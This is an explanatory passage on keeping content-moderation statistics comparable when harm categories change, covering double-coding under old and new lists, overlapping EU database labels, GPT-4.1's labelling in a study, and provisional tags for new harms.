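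Statisticians deal with this by labelling one set of cases under both lists. When the United States adopted the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, officials coded a large set of death certificates under both the ninth and tenth revisions and published the ratios between the resulting counts. A platform could do the same with a few thousand items. If 1,000 counted as harassment under the old list and 850 under the new one, analysts could multiply older harassment figures by 0.85 for a rough comparison. The method works only if the platform has kept the content, so it can't be used on the EU database, which never held the content.

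Every new category also creates a boundary that reviewers have to apply. The revised EU list has both "cyber violence" and "cyber violence against women". In the study by Ranucci and colleagues, GPT-4.1 applied the narrower label 19 times, and in 18 of those cases it applied the broader one too. Platforms write their rules in gender-neutral language, so the text rarely gives a reason to choose the narrower category. The categories in *AEGIS2.0* also overlap, since the man's letters could be manipulation, deception or simply unethical. NVIDIA's annotators could choose several labels, so they didn't have to pick one, but this makes the totals harder to interpret. If reviewers must choose one, they may split the same harm among three categories, and each count may look too small to deserve attention.

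Ranucci and colleagues suggest adding a second compulsory field to the EU template to record whether a rule concerns harm, commerce, procedure or eligibility. This would separate product listings with advertising text from content that might hurt someone. They also want to add categories for particular types of service to a common core, so that platforms remain comparable. They present these as ideas to test. Each would cause another break in the data, and the new fields would help only if platforms stopped filling them with standard text.

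A platform can put off some of these problems by starting with a provisional tag. Reviewers would keep the letters under "other" and add a tag such as "poses as a dead relative", with a sentence about what happened. The main categories and their trend lines would stay the same while the platform learned how often the harm occurred and which cases were hard to classify. If it later created a full category, it could move the tagged cases without reading them all again. It would still need to search the cases labelled "safe" before the tag existed.
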